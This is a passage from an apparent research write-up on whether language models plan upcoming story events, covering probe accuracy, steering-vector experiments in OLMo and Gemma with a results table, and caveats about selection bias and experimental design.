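For events further ahead, the probes did not reliably outperform predictions made from the text. A quarrel in one scene makes a later reconciliation more likely, for example, and a reader could predict that without access to the model. The information about the next event is more likely to be something the model has prepared. A predictor that used only the most recent text did better than the main baselines in three of the four models but still did worse than the probes, though a stronger text predictor might reduce the probes' advantage further.

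### Steering the events

Jung and colleagues turned the probe for relationship events into a steering vector. They added it to the state at the last prompt token and at every token the model wrote, then had the new stories labelled in the same way. In OLMo, the two highest steering strengths shifted the share of relationship events in the intended direction.

| Strength | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
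| 16 | +17.1 points | −24.4 points |
| 32 | +26.1 points | −32.7 points |

A random vector of the same length reduced the share, but the probe's vector still had a different effect in both directions. The intervention also changed the other two kinds of event, so it wasn't very selective. Adding the vector at strength 32 also damaged some of the writing. Of 100 stories, eight became disruptively repetitive and seven contained no events.

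The same method failed in Gemma. The probe predicted the next event at least as well as in OLMo, but at higher strengths, adding and subtracting its direction both reduced the share of relationship events, and many stories broke down. Shafran and Geva's work on capacity and alignment suggests that this may be because a direction can classify states well but have little useful effect on the output. Jung and colleagues didn't measure capacity or alignment, and the two models may also need different layers or strengths.

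How Jung and colleagues chose OLMo makes its result look somewhat stronger than it is. They tried both models on 30 stories per condition, continued with the one that worked, and included those 30 stories in the final 100. The effects are probably too large for this selection to explain, but they show only what is possible in one model.

Even in OLMo, the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses its information about the next event. Adding the vector at every token may work much like a standing instruction to write about relationships, which would change the mix of events whether or not the model plans ahead. The rhyme experiments in Gemma 3 27B were more specific because they replaced the state only at the line break. An equivalent test for stories would change the state only at the end of one event, let the model compute all later states, and check whether the next event changes type.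 If the sentences before that event also changed to prepare for it, that would be much better evidence of a plan.
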